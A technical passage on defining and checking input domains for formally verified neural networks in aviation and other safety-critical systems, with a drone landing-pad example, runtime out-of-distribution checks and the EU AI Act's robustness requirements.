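EASA suggests checking whether a data set is complete by dividing each parameter's range into intervals, which splits the domain into boxes, and counting the data points in each box. With ten intervals per parameter, five parameters give 100,000 boxes and ten give 10 billion, so the method is practical only for a few parameters. Stefani et al. (2026) see a fundamental engineering gap between the demand for complete coverage and what applicants can demonstrate. They call this demand a mandate, although EASA presents Issue 02 as a first set of objectives and leaves the choice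 of methods to expert judgement in each case.

Data can cover every part of the input domain and still have the wrong proportions. EASA therefore treats representativeness as a separate question and mentions standard tests for comparing distributions, such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 60% of the training images but only 30% of those seen in operation come from below 2,000 feet, the gap is at least 30 percentage points.

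Testing one parameter at a time can overlook missing combinations. Suppose that half of all landings happen at night and half happen in snow, and the data have the same proportions, but every picture of snow was taken in the daytime. The data would pass both tests, even though they contain no pictures of snow at night. Counting the points in each box would reveal the empty one.

EASA warns that such parameters may be too shallow for images, because nobody can list all possible backgrounds. For these cases, it suggests a *discriminator*, a program that estimates the probability that a data set comes from the expected distribution.

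### From "good daylight" to pixel values

Neither ISO 34503 nor EASA's guidance explains in detail how to turn an operating condition into limits on a network's inputs. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticizes EASA's framework for this and calls for a traceable link between the system's operational domain, the AI component's design domain and the network itself.

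Suppose a drone uses a network to find a marked landing pad in camera images, and its operator wants to fly only in good daylight. An engineer could proceed like this:

1. **Turn daylight into hours.** Torens and Gupta (2025) give operation from 10 am to 2 pm as an example of a constraint. The clock ignores the season. In Helsinki, at 10 am by the sun, the sun stands about 48 degrees above the horizon in late June but only 3 degrees in late December. The limit also excludes a bright June afternoon at 3 pm.
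2. **Turn hours into light.** The engineer measures the light on test flights and sets a range of 5,000 to 80,000 lux. This loses the direction of the light, so the reading may be the same whether or not the shadow of a tree falls across the pad.
3. **Turn light into a change in the image.** The camera's automatic exposure corrects most of the variation. From test pictures, the engineer estimates that the rest amounts to multiplying every pixel intensity by one factor c between 0.8 and 1.25, with any result above 1 cut to 1. The formula leaves out the noise in darker pictures and the colour of a low sun.
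4. **Choose the original images.** The engineer applies the factor to 500 photographs of landing pads. Every other pad, height and viewing angle is now outside the domain.
5. **Give the verifier its limits.** If the verifier accepts only a separate range for each pixel, an intensity of 0.2 becomes a range from 0.16 to 0.25, and 0.8 becomes 0.64 to 1. The pixels no longer have to change together.

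The last step only enlarges the domain, and an input layer that computes the pixels from c, like the one for brightness described earlier, would avoid that. The first four steps are more dangerous because they can leave out conditions that the drone will meet, and a verifier cannot detect the omission. If verification succeeds, the engineer has a proof that the network finds the pad in 500 particular photographs when one factor changes their brightness, so calling the network "verified for daylight" would greatly exaggerate the result.

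A record of the steps also shows which ones to redo after a change. For example, if a new camera has different automatic exposure, the hours and light levels stay the same, but the range of c is out of date.

### Checking inputs during use

A running system can check whether each input lies in the domain before anyone relies on the output. ISO 34503 does not cover requirements for such monitoring. Torens and Gupta include supervision of the environment during operation and a check that conditions match the training distribution.

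Range checks are the simplest. For ACAS Xu, a program compares five numbers with their limits. But sensors sometimes return "not a number", a special floating-point value for which every comparison is false. A program that rejects x if x < l or x > u would accept this value, while one that accepts x only if l ≤ x and x ≤ u would reject it. The check also tests the sensor's reading, not the true quantity, so the specification has to allow for sensor error, as the one for the car in a crosswind does.

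For text, the program counts tokens with the network's own tokenizer. It has to count them before truncating the text, because truncation brings every text within the length limit.

Local domains are harder to check. If the domain consists of all texts within two typing errors of some original, the system receives only the text with the errors, not the original. It can instead run the verifier on the text it received. If every text within two edits of that one gets the same label, the original would have had this label too, since the distance is the same in both directions. LipsLev is fast enough to make this practical.

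The drone has a similar problem, but the same solution doesn't work as well. Its clock and light meter can confirm that the time and light are within the limits, but the proof covers only 500 photographs and brighter or darker copies of them. A new picture of another pad isn't one of these, so it is outside the domain of the proof even if the time and light pass the check.

Where no attribute gives a clear test, engineers use detectors that estimate how unfamiliar an input is. ISO/IEC's draft mentions two measures of a network's uncertainty that could serve this purpose. The first is the Shannon entropy of the output probabilities, which is high when the network spreads its probability over several labels. For the second, Monte Carlo dropout, engineers run the network several times with randomly chosen units switched off and measure how much the outputs vary. According to the draft, the repeated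 runs take a lot of computation.

Low output entropy is weak evidence that an input resembles the training data. For example, suppose a network with one input x assigns "yes" a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−2x)), and its training inputs all lay between −2 and 2. At x = 1, the probability is 0.88 and the entropy is about 0.53 bits. At x = 10, far outside the training data, the probability is almost exactly 1 and the entropy falls to almost 0.

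### How the guarantee depends on the check

Suppose a verifier has proved condition P for every input in D. An input that the system accepts can then break P only if it lies outside D and the check misses it. If q is the share of inputs outside D and m is the share of those that the check misses, then

> the share of inputs that the system accepts and that break P is at most q × m.

An exact check has m = 0. For a detector, suppose that it misses 10% of the inputs outside D and wrongly rejects 5% of those inside. Out of 100,000 inputs, the numbers would be:

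| | Ordinary weather (q = 1%) | Snowstorm (q = 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Outside D | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Outside D but accepted | 100 | 5,000 |
| Inside D but rejected | 4,950 | 2,500 |
| Share of accepted inputs that lie outside D | 0.11% | 9.5% |

The proof and the detector are the same across the columns, but the share of accepted inputs without a proof is about 90 times higher in the snowstorm. Anyone reporting a single percentage for "inputs covered" would therefore also need to state the weather.

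In ordinary weather, about 85% of the alarms in this example are false. A camera that takes ten pictures a second would produce a false alarm roughly every two seconds, and an operator would soon ignore the alarms. Requiring three alarms in a row would help less than it seems, because consecutive pictures look alike, so the detector tends to repeat its mistakes.

The miss rate m depends on the inputs used to measure it. A detector tested on unfamiliar images of snow and fog, for example, may do much worse on images taken with mud on the lens. Nobody can draw a representative sample of everything outside D. An attacker who knows the detector can also look for inputs that it fails to flag, and m is 1 on any they find.

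Rejecting an input helps only if something safe happens next. In ISO/IEC's draft, a system can count as robust through organisational measures, such as handing control to an operator when it detects a perturbation. The assessment can then focus on the detection. The specification should also include the time available for a handover, because an operator who needs ten seconds to take over can't help when a car needs a decision within one second.

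### What European law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their life cycle. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. The article doesn't require a specified input domain or a proof of robustness.

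Under Article 8, a system must meet the requirements in light of its intended purpose, which Article 3 defines to include the specific context and conditions of use that the provider states. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to give the level of robustness for which the provider tested the system, along with known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. A provider could disclose those circumstances partly by describing the domain and what happens outside it. For the drone, the provider would list the pads, heights and angles in the 500 photographs, as well as the hours of daylight.

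The Act leaves the technical detail to European standards. A provider who follows a harmonised standard, meaning one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal for this purpose, is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. An ISO/IEC standard doesn't create this presumption by itself. But the two systems overlap, since ISO/IEC prepared the published standard on formal methods together with CEN/CLC/JTC 21, the European committee on AI.

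The Act handles aviation separately, through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation regulation. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the section of the Act that contains Article 15. EASA expects evidence that a system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". Its suggested questions for aviation authorities cover the boundaries of that domain, the uses the applicant should rule out and how the operator will notice when the data begin to change.
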